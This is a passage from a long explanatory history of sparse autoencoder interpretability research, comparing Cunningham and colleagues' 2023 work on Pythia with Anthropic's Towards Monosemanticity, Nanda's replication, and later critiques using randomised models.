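These results suggest that the 2023 comparison underestimated ICA, which still matched the autoencoder in layer 4. The size of the underestimate is unknown because Liu and Han did not study Pythia or use the autointerpretability score. The autoencoder's advantage over neurons, random directions and PCA is unaffected, but its advantage over ICA is less certain, and so is the claim that finding readable directions required a sparse autoencoder. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute, and sparse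 autoencoders when researchers need a larger and more detailed dictionary.

### Swapping one name for another

To find out whether the model uses the features, the team tried to change a specific behaviour by changing a few of them. They used indirect object identification, a task in which a model should complete text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

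They made a target sentence by replacing Bob with another name, such as Vanessa. They wanted the model to behave as if it were processing the target sentence when it was processing the original. The experiment used the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, near the middle of its 24 layers, and had four steps.

1. Run the model on the target sentence, and record its output and the strength c̄ of every feature at every token.
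2. Run the model on the original sentence up to layer 11, and compute the strengths c there.
3. For a chosen set F of features, replace the activation vector xᵢ at each token i with x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ∈F (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) fⱼ, where fⱼ is the direction of feature j.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its output with the output for the target sentence.

Cunningham et al. measured the remaining difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. To choose which features to change, they used ACDC, an existing algorithm for finding circuits, to rank the features by how much each one helped on 50 examples. They then changed the first feature on the list, then the first two, and so on, and repeated the procedure with principal components.

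The autoencoder's features brought the output closer to the target with fewer changes, and with smaller changes to the activations, than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from the larger number of directions.

Principal components eventually did better if the team changed enough of them. The reason lies in the formula. Write x = x̂ + e for the original sentence and x̄ = x̂̄ + ē for the target, where e and ē are the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Changing every feature gives

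x + (x̂̄ − x̂) = x̂̄ + e = x̄ + (e − ē)

The result still differs from the target by e − ē. A full set of principal components has no reconstruction error, so it can reach the target exactly. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately and stopped further from the target.

The experiment shows that the features separate the information about the name more cleanly than principal components do. It covers one simple behaviour, and the team did not try neurons or ICA on it. They expected similar results on other tasks because they had not trained the autoencoder on this one, but they left testing this for later work.

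### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

Riggs Smith also studied a few features by hand. One responded mainly to apostrophes, though its weaker activations included other punctuation. It did not respond to every apostrophe, and the dictionary had separate features for those in "I'll" and similar words, for those in "don't" and "won't", and for the one after the O in names such as O'Brien.

To find out what the feature did, the team subtracted just enough of its direction from the activation vector to switch the feature off. For example, if the vector extends 1.2 units along the direction and the offset is −0.4, the feature has a strength of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.4 units, which the offset cancels. Projecting out the whole direction would remove those 0.4 units too. The score of the token "s" fell most, as expected of a feature that helps the model continue "Dave'" or "let'".

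The team looked for the same information in the stream's ordinary coordinates. The best coordinate they found responded to many apostrophes when it was most active, but to unrelated tokens when its activation was moderate or low. However, the team had selected the feature as an example by searching with a sentence that contained an apostrophe, and it was not the most active feature in that sentence.

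They also traced what activated a feature in the last layer that promoted various forms of the closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which it reached at least half its maximum strength, switched off each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much this weakened the parenthesis feature. Repeating the procedure for the most important ones gives a tree of causes running back through the layers. Earlier features in the tree responded to situations that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

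Many features in different layers responded to much the same thing and pointed in similar directions, as one would expect in a residual stream, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Such a tree therefore shows partly how the model computes a feature and partly how it carries one forward. The team had also tried to find the connections directly from the model's weights by passing a feature's direction through the MLP of the next layer, but this gave no meaningful matches.

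### Reconstruction error and publication

The features left out a substantial part of the model's information. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. In the post announcing the paper, the team reported a preliminary increase of only 2.6 for one layer of GPT-2 Small, but they had trained that autoencoder partly to preserve the model's output, which gave it an advantage on this test. The team wrote that they had not found all the features after about four months of work by three main researchers.

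Those three were Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs Smith, whom the preprint marks as equal contributors. Cunningham worked on the scoring and the MLP results, Ewart on the name-swapping experiment, and Riggs Smith on the individual features and circuits. Cunningham and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv on 15 September 2023 and a third version on 4 October, the day *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

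One early reader complained that the paper had no section on related work and cited mostly other AI safety teams. Cunningham replied that he had searched for work on sparse coding of model activations and found little beyond Yun and colleagues' study of BERT. He had not looked much at attempts to make networks sparse during training, and he promised to add them. The revised paper has a related work section, which cites three of the works the reader listed.

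Cunningham and colleagues also presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on attributing model behaviour, with an abstract that leaves out the name-swapping result. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024 with Huben as first author, followed by Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Ewart and Sharkey. Later papers therefore cite the work as either "Cunningham et al., 2023" or "Huben et al., 2024".

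## Towards Monosemanticity, October 2023

While Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of a public model, Bricken and colleagues studied one layer of a much simpler model in far more detail. Their transformer has one attention block and one MLP with 512 neurons. Earlier work at Anthropic had explained a one-layer model without an MLP, but Bricken and colleagues called the version with an MLP "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

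### A one-layer model and its dictionaries

A model this small probably has fewer features than a large one, so small dictionaries that take little compute to train might cover most of them. Its size also let the team train it for far longer than usual, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, which they hoped would give it cleaner representations. No layers follow the MLP, so each feature has a nearly linear effect on the model's scores for possible next tokens. The team could therefore calculate that effect from the weights.

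This near-linearity also makes features more likely to be directions in this model than in a deeper one, so the results might not carry over. The team was somewhat reassured that others had already found interpretable features in multilayer models.

They trained two of these transformers, which differed only in their random seed, and trained dictionaries of many sizes on both, from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072. The dictionary they examined most closely has 4,096 features.

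### The training recipe

The autoencoder has the generic form, except that the encoder first subtracts the decoder's offset b:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The features therefore describe how a vector differs from a typical one. Training starts with b at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The team added this pre-encoder bias after tests on artificial data with an offset. Their earlier dictionary learning experiments had shown a signal at the true number of features, but the autoencoder did not show it without the bias.

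The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the encoder can tilt the detectors of similar features away from each other. The team also improved how it kept every dictionary direction at length 1. At first it rescaled the directions after each training step, which discarded part of an update that the optimiser had already counted. Removing that part of the gradient before each step lowered the loss slightly.

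At four points early in training, the team reset dead neurons, which they defined as hidden neurons that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They ran the autoencoder on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead neuron, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that input. They set the neuron's dictionary direction to the chosen input, scaled to length 1. Its encoder vector pointed the same way but had only a fifth of the average length for live neurons, so the neuron would at first fire weakly and only on similar inputs. This "resampling" gave more interpretable features and a lower loss, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

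The team collected activations from 40 million passages, taking 250 tokens from each, and trained on just over 8 billion of the resulting vectors without using any of them twice. They also found that features looked "sharper" to them with more training data. One reason to expect this is that a larger dataset contains more examples of rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion vectors, but only 50 times in 50 million.

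The team did not test each of these choices separately, because they had introduced them at different times and the choices affect one another. They offer the recipe as advice based on theory and experience.

They also found no single number that showed whether a dictionary was good. Instead, they inspected features, measured the reconstruction error, tested on artificial data and checked how often each feature fired. The frequencies often formed two clusters. Almost all features in the more frequent cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one were, so the team concluded that the rare cluster was an artefact of training. They suspected that it also partly explained the two groups Robert Huben had seen when he compared dictionaries. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 belonged to the rare cluster. The team excluded both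 groups from their evaluations, leaving 3,636 features.

### The Arabic script feature

To show that a feature can be a meaningful part of the model, the team chose four features that a program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. These characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, so the program could estimate how much more likely a piece of text was under the hypothesis "this is Arabic script" than in the data overall.

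Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% at the feature's lowest activations to 98% at activations above 5.

The feature misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another Arabic feature fired on all five. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. Its activations still had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's output over 40 million tokens. The gap at "al-" resembles what later researchers call absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the term for a general feature that systematically fails to fire in cases that more specialised features handle.

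The team next tested how the feature affects the model's output. They multiplied its direction by the weights that turn MLP activations into token scores. Most tokens scored near zero, but a small separate group, mainly Arabic characters and parts of them, scored high. They then removed the feature's contribution while the model processed real text. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while predictions of the full stop, which other scripts also use, improved. Finally, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced Arabic text. The autoencoder's training didn't use the model's output, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the direction.

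No single neuron detects Arabic script as the feature does. The team looked at the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found only one example in Arabic script across all the neurons. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so the feature lowers the activity of those neurons. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Combining languages in one neuron does the model little harm, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

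The second transformer has a feature whose activations correlate with this one at 0.91. The other three features gave similar results:

| Feature | Correlation with the program's test | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 text | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Base64 represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The team blamed the base64 feature's low score mostly on the program, which also accepts hexadecimal numbers, while the dictionary has a separate feature for those. They also said they had cherry-picked the four features for being easy to test.

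### How readable the typical feature is

For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric gave up to 14 points for how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the feature promoted. Anthropic's earlier SoLU test had used only the strongest activations, so this time he scored 412 groups of examples from the whole range. The median group for a feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. These scores all come from one rater, who had co-written both the paper and the rubric.

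Features matched their interpretations better when they activated strongly than when they activated weakly. One possible cause is that a feature's learned direction differs slightly from the ideal one, which would make the feature respond weakly to other things.

The team also automated the test with OpenAI's procedure, using Claude 2 in place of GPT-4. Claude wrote an explanation of a feature from 49 examples, then used it to predict the activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In a further test, Claude used the explanation to judge which tokens the feature would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

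The predictions of activations look weaker on ordinary text. The 60 examples contained far more activations than a random sample would, and when the team weighted them to correct for this, many features scored close to zero. This is partly because features fire so rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and the predictions made from an explanation include every case but also a false alarm on one token in 1,000. Then about ten in eleven predicted activations are wrong, even though the explanation may be roughly right.

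As another check, "Towards Monosemanticity" trained an autoencoder on a scrambled version of the transformer, made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Claude's predictions of activations had a higher median score for the scrambled model than for the trained one. The scrambled model had many features that fire on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which are trivial to explain. Among the remaining features, those of the trained model scored higher. Jermyn also rated the trained model's features higher, and results on the promoted-token test were at chance for the scrambled model.

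In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a revision of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues write that automated scores effectively separated trained from randomised models in Anthropic's control. That fits only part of what Bricken and colleagues reported. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and often found similar scores for trained and randomised versions, especially in the larger models. Features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Anthropic's tests of how features affect the output are therefore more convincing than its automated scores.

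### How much of the layer the features recover

Readable features could still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure this, the team replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss with all MLP activations set to zero, and L₁ its loss with the reconstructions, the share recovered is

(L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

The main dictionary recovered 79%. A dictionary of 131,072 features, trained with a weak sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%.

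These figures overstate how well the method works, as the team acknowledged. Setting every activation to zero damages the model badly, so almost any sensible replacement recovers some of the loss. The team reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. Each further percentage point probably requires more features than the last, because the missing features are rare.

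The share recovered also doesn't measure how well people understand the features. A stricter test would replace each activation with the value predicted from its written explanation. The team estimated that running this test on 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries added new subjects and also divided existing ones among several features, which the team called feature splitting. With 512 features, one feature covered all base64 text. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 many more.

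Two of the three base64 features respond mainly to letters and to digits. The digit feature is less likely to predict another digit because two digits in a row usually form one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for. It puzzled them until they noticed that it fired on strings such as "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

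Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. A small dictionary had a feature for the letter P at the start of a word, which seemed odd because the model does not need an MLP to predict what usually follows a P. In larger dictionaries, this feature split into many features for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction. Splitting does not always produce a tree, because features can also merge as the dictionary grows.

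Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters with similar effects on the output. A smaller dictionary would then give a coarser summary of the same set, and its exact size would matter less than they had thought. But they also considered that some features might form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

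One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The L1 penalty encourages this because it is smaller when one feature represents "the" in physics than when two separate features represent "the" and "physics". The team nevertheless thought the model itself partly works this way. A model with separate features for "the" and "physics" could only add their effects, making all words that follow "the" and all words common in physics more likely. A combined feature can raise the probability of just the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

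Later work has made the idea of a single true set of features less plausible. Shi and colleagues point out that the training objective can favour split features even if the features behind the data have no coarse and fine levels. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that when a dictionary is doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts, while the rest resemble those in the smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that a second autoencoder trained on the dictionary directions of the first can often break them down further. Anthropic's team wrote in a follow-up on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true" ones, or that it had found them all.

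### The same features in a second model

The team used the two transformers to test whether features were artefacts of one training run, in which case a second run should give different ones. They could not compare feature directions, because neuron 5 in one model does not correspond to neuron 5 in the other, so they ran both models on the same text and correlated the activations. They matched each feature in the first model's main dictionary with the most similar feature from the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way.

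"Towards Monosemanticity" found that features with similar activations generally had similar effects on the token that actually came next, though their effects across all possible tokens could differ. In the most extreme case, two features that fire on abbreviated names of PLOS journals had activations correlated at 0.98, but their effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. The negative correlation came from thousands of small effects on tokens that were already implausible there.

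Some of the same features had also appeared in other models. Anthropic's SoLU models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and capital letters, and Logan Riggs Smith had found features for German text and capitalised titles in Pythia.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found less agreement in what should have been an easier test. They changed only the autoencoder's random seed, keeping the language model and data the same. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the features matched, and in a much larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 30% did. They counted a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's median correlation. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like Anthropic's, agreed more often across seeds than the newer type that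 produced those percentages, and smaller dictionaries agreed more often than larger ones.

Features that do not reappear across training runs may not matter much individually. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. As a group, the unstable features can still reflect a structure that every run finds but divides up differently. Anthropic's claim that its features are largely universal therefore holds up better for the important features than for the dictionary as a whole.

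### Features that trigger one another

The team also noticed features that activate in sequence as the model generates text, and compared them to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states. The simplest example is the base64 feature, which promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" and fires again when the model generates one of them.

Two features together produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One fires on the words in capitals and the other on the underscores, and each makes the text that triggers the other more likely. The model handles Tamil similarly, because each character typically takes two tokens. One feature fires on the first token and predicts the second, and another fires on the second and predicts the start of a new character. A system of four features produces simple HTML.

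In a large dictionary, the team found a chain of features that together reproduce part of a phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase must have appeared many times in the training data. The team was surprised that a layer of 512 neurons could represent anything so specific.

The features in these systems interact only through the text that the model has written, whereas features in an ordinary circuit act on one another inside the network. The model learned each feature to predict human text, and the loops follow from regularities in that text. Most of the team's examples come from the 512-feature dictionary, where the systems are easy to draw. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits into several.

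### Neel Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published a replication by one of them, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He gave the details in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* and released his code and two trained autoencoders. His public one-layer model had 2,048 neurons, was trained on web text and Python code, and, unlike Anthropic's, used the GELU activation function. He trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

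Nanda replicated the main result. Six of the first eight features he looked at, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable. One responded to capitalised titles and another to phrases such as "and I". The reconstructions recovered 92% of the MLP's contribution to the loss, measured against setting the activations to zero. Replacing every activation with its average recovered 25% without any features. Measured against that baseline instead, his autoencoder recovered about 89%.

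Nanda was surprised by how many neurons each feature used. He called a feature dense if its ten most important neurons accounted for less than about 35% of its squared decoder weights, and 92% of the features were dense. About 4% relied mainly on one neuron and another 4% on two to ten. The weights were much more uneven than those of random directions, which showed that individual neurons still mattered. But he could explain how a network might compute a feature from a handful of neurons, and not how it might compute a dense one.

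Nanda also found that about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired at once. A second autoencoder, trained with a different random seed, learned nearly the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda couldn't work out what the direction meant, and when he forced the encoder to avoid it, a new cluster formed around another direction. Removing the rare features reduced the recovered loss only from 92% to 91%, so the useful part of the dictionary was about 6,500 features, or roughly three per neuron.

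In February 2024, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic proposed an explanation for the cluster and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. Some features never learn a useful direction, and training makes them fire less. The pre-encoder bias allows this to happen in the same way for all of them. Some neurons are only weakly active throughout the data, so subtracting the bias leaves a nearly constant value for each of them. A feature with weights of the opposite sign on these neurons gets a nearly constant negative input, which keeps it off. Because the same neurons can keep all of these features off, their encoder directions end up alike. On this explanation, the cluster comes from the training method and has no meaning in the language model, as the team had suspected in October.

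Nanda's training had flaws. He gave dead features random new weights instead of using Anthropic's more careful scheme, which may be why his rare cluster was so much larger. A bug also let the dictionary directions change length. He also thought the original design might be inefficient. In his model, the 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP activations cannot affect the output, but the autoencoder still has to reconstruct them. Anthropic's model has the same ratio, with 512 neurons and 128 dimensions. Nanda suggested training on the MLP's output instead.

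### The cost of scaling

Bricken and colleagues considered larger models one of the most important next steps. In their example, a dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons would have a million features, and the encoder and decoder would need 10 billion weights each. Many of the features would be rare, so the autoencoder might need a substantial part of the language model's training data. The team thought the autoencoder could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain, as Conjecture had feared ten months earlier. They did not know how the best dictionary size or the necessary amount of data would grow with the model. They were still optimistic because the problem now looked like one of engineering and scale, which AI companies are good at.

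Even with a complete dictionary, people would still have to work out how millions of features combine to produce a model's behaviour. The team saw automated interpretation as one answer but noted that leaving AI to understand AI "may not be fully satisfying".

Researchers soon overcame the size limit. In 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* described a dictionary of 16 million features that OpenAI trained for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, five times as many as Anthropic had used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, described features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

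## How the two 2023 papers compare and what their agreement shows

Three days after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, Robert Huben of the Cunningham team compared the two methods in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. He believed both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, and he regarded the overlap as a form of replication. Agreement between two teams makes it less likely that a result came from an accident in one team's setup, but both could still have made the same mistake, so the strength of this evidence depends on what they did differently.

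### The two designs

The table follows Huben's comparison, with additions and corrections from the two papers.

| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Two one-layer models trained for the study |
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Training text of the language model | 300 billion tokens of the Pile | 100 billion tokens of the Pile |
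| Activations decomposed | Mainly the residual stream | MLP activations |
| Expansion factor | Mostly 2 | 8 in the main dictionary, 1 to 256 overall |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate |
| Offsets (biases) | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training data of the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens (Huben's post); 5 to 50 million vectors (paper) | 8 billion vectors |
| Dead neurons | Left alone | Reset at four points in training |
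| Scoring models | GPT-4 for explanations, GPT-3.5 for predictions | Claude 2 for both |
| Tests run by this team only | Comparison with PCA and ICA; name swapping; tracing causes across layers | Blind human ratings; promoted-token test; holding a feature at a high value; second model; scrambled model |

Anthropic used much more training data, even relative to dictionary size. By Huben's figure, a typical dictionary for Pythia-70M had about 10,000 training vectors per feature, while Anthropic's main dictionary had about 2 million.

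The difference in offsets is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's encoder subtracts the decoder's offset b from its input, but

E(x − b) + c = Ex + (c − Eb)

so an ordinary encoder offset can do the same job, as Huben pointed out. The real difference is that the Cunningham team's decoder has no offset. Its features therefore have to reproduce the average activation vector as well, and the L1 penalty charges for this on every token.

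Both teams otherwise used the same core design and kind of loss. According to Huben, Logan Riggs Smith had also applied the design successfully to the output of attention blocks.

### Tied or separate weights

Readers of Huben's post were most curious about the difference in weights. One asked whether separate weights were good because they made the autoencoder more expressive, or bad because they made it more likely to exploit nonlinearity.

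The Cunningham team had tied the weights mainly because they expected the same direction to detect a feature and to represent it. In his reply, Aidan Ewart added that Hoagy Cunningham thought tied weights were closer to how an MLP might use a feature, by taking a dot product with its direction. Ewart was not convinced, because separate weights let the encoder subtract the projection onto an overlapping feature, which could reduce interference if the two features never occur together. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their three base64 features, whose encoder directions pointed further apart than their decoder directions.

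Neel Nanda made the same argument in his replication, and he also compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions in his own autoencoder. Leaving out the very rare features, the median cosine similarity between them was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 neurons would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the encoder and decoder were clearly related. But they differed enough that Nanda concluded they do different things and should not be tied.

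When the cosine between a feature's encoder vector and its decoder direction is 0.5, three quarters of the encoder vector's squared length is perpendicular to the decoder direction. If the decoder direction has length 1, the encoder vector must have length 2 to give a strength of 1 when the feature is present alone at that strength, ignoring the offset. The perpendicular part may cancel interference from other features, as Nanda suggested. Some of it may also be left over from the random starting weights, because training does little to remove components along which the data barely vary. The low cosine shows that training did not make the encoder and decoder directions match, but it does not show that the whole difference is useful.

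Huben defended tied weights for other reasons. They make the autoencoder easier to explain, because each feature has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. He also thought they made it cleaner to switch a feature off. Suppose a feature has strength 5, and a researcher subtracts 5 times its encoder direction from the activations. With tied weights, the reconstruction also loses 5 times that direction, apart from interference. With separate weights, it loses 5 times the decoder direction, which doesn't match what the researcher subtracted.

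This objection has less force against Anthropic's procedure, which subtracts the decoder direction. If the strength is f, subtracting fd changes it to

f − f(w · d)

which is zero when w · d = 1. Tied weights with directions of length 1 guarantee this. A reader of Nanda's post noticed that training had produced nearly the same result in Anthropic's autoencoder, where the dot products for ordinary features were tightly concentrated near 1. The pattern in Nanda's looked very similar.

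Huben also asked why researchers who gave up tied weights should not use a deeper encoder too. Ewart replied that classical dictionary learning had worked less well for Anthropic, although it could reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. He thought sparse features might stop being readable as autoencoders became more expressive. Separate weights make the encoder somewhat more flexible, but it is still one matrix and a ReLU.

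The two papers disagree less about tied weights than their designs suggest. Cunningham and colleagues also got better results with separate weights on MLP activations, the kind Anthropic and Nanda studied. Anthropic later moved to the residual stream and kept separate weights, as Huben noted in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*. This shows that separate weights work there, but not that tied weights would have done worse. Huben had said in 2023 that the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to settle the question.

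### Features that both teams reported

Bricken and colleagues compared their features with those in Riggs Smith's July post about the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Both lists include a feature for German text and features for titles with capitalised words, and both teams found many features that respond to a single token. Nanda's model also had a title feature.

The teams matched these features by description. Neither paper reports running both dictionaries on the same text and correlating the activations, as Anthropic did for its own two models. Matching by description can pair features that behave differently and miss features that behave alike. When Huben compared two of Anthropic's later dictionaries for the same model, he found counterparts in the larger one for only 7 of 22 safety-related features in the smaller one.

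The German and title features that Bricken and colleagues cite come from their 512-feature dictionary, which is not overcomplete, so these matches do not support the claim that the model represents more features than it has neurons. Finding these features also did not always require a sparse autoencoder, since a single neuron dominated Nanda's title feature.

Other matches are more informative because they involve a different method. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had used sparse linear probes, classifiers that detect a chosen property from a few neurons, to find features for French text and prime factors. Bricken and colleagues found similar features without choosing the properties in advance. A flaw peculiar to the autoencoder's loss would not explain this match.

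Of the three kinds of feature that both papers report, single-token features are the weakest evidence. The input already contains each token's identity, so a network could carry this information without having learned anything about language.

### What a randomised transformer can reproduce

The two teams found readable features despite using different models, layers, weights and amounts of data, so the result was not an accident of one setup. Bricken and colleagues went further and regarded the work on multilayer models as corroboration that their features were "not just telling us about the data distribution" but reflected how the model functions. The agreement alone does not show this, because similar features could come from the text the two teams shared. Both studied language models trained on the Pile and trained their autoencoders on activations from the Pile.

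Heap and colleagues often found that descriptions of sparse autoencoder features scored similarly for trained and randomised Pythia models, which shows how much an autoencoder can find in a model that has learned nothing. The team replaced the weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix, and trained autoencoders on the resulting models' activations. They used a language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, they gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

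In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell to about chance, so the scoring method did not rate all features highly. Readable features thus required each token to have a consistent vector, but not a trained network.

Linear algebra offers one explanation. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of features, x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

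Wx = Σᵢ fᵢ(Wdᵢ)

A random matrix changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so it can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text, and an autoencoder may recover that structure from the output. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a ReLU could preserve sparse structure and perhaps increase it. So two teams could find the same features in different models even if neither model had learned them.

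It is less clear how far this applies to the scores in the Cunningham paper, which came from Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues write that randomised models scored relatively low at that size, although they stress in their appendix how similar the results were. They also used a different scoring method from Cunningham and colleagues and a different type of autoencoder, with an expansion factor of 64. For Pythia-410M, they report that the scores did not distinguish trained from randomised models, but Cunningham and colleagues used that model for name swapping, which does not rely on written descriptions.

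Even where trained and randomised models have similar scores, the finding does not overturn the comparison with neurons, because Cunningham and colleagues compared different directions within the same trained model and found the autoencoder's easier to describe. The results from randomised models cast doubt on the inference that a direction must have been learned by the model if it is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

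*SAEBench* (2025) followed up on their work using Pythia-1B. Autoencoders for the trained model did much better on most measures that used labelled concepts, including sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a chosen concept. But their automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher, and autoencoders for the randomised model did better on one test of whether features could selectively disrupt classifiers. *SAEBench* warns that this last result may be misleading because classifiers are less accurate on a randomised model. The same problem makes the results that favour the trained model harder to interpret. The findings support the view that training adds something, and largely confirm that automated interpretability scores are poor at detecting it.

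Anthropic had found the same problem with the automated scores of its scrambled transformer, but its promoted-token test distinguished the scrambled model from the trained one. The name-swapping test also depends on behaviour that a random network lacks. These two tests support the papers' claims better than the papers' similar interpretability scores do. Because the teams designed them differently, the tests are also less likely to share an error.

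### Random directions in a trained model

Even when the language model is trained, the autoencoder's own directions may not be meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some runs, they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values. In others, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

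The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. If s is the starting direction and t is any direction perpendicular to it, the autoencoder can learn

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

which keeps a cosine of 0.8 with s but also has a cosine of 0.6 with t. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's residual stream, that is far more alignment than chance would give. The fully fixed versions are a stricter test, and Korznikov and colleagues report that they also remained competitive.

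Their experiment on artificial data shows how two teams could agree and still miss most of the features. The data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all of those were among the most common. Separate teams using such methods would tend to agree on the common features while missing the same rare ones.

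Neither 2023 paper included a sparse autoencoder with random directions as a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues scored random directions, but without a trained encoder to decide when each should be active. Anthropic scrambled the language model's weights but let the autoencoder learn its directions. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the shared success came from finding the right directions and how much came from having a large dictionary and using only a few entries at a time.

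## Who built on whom, and who has been credited since

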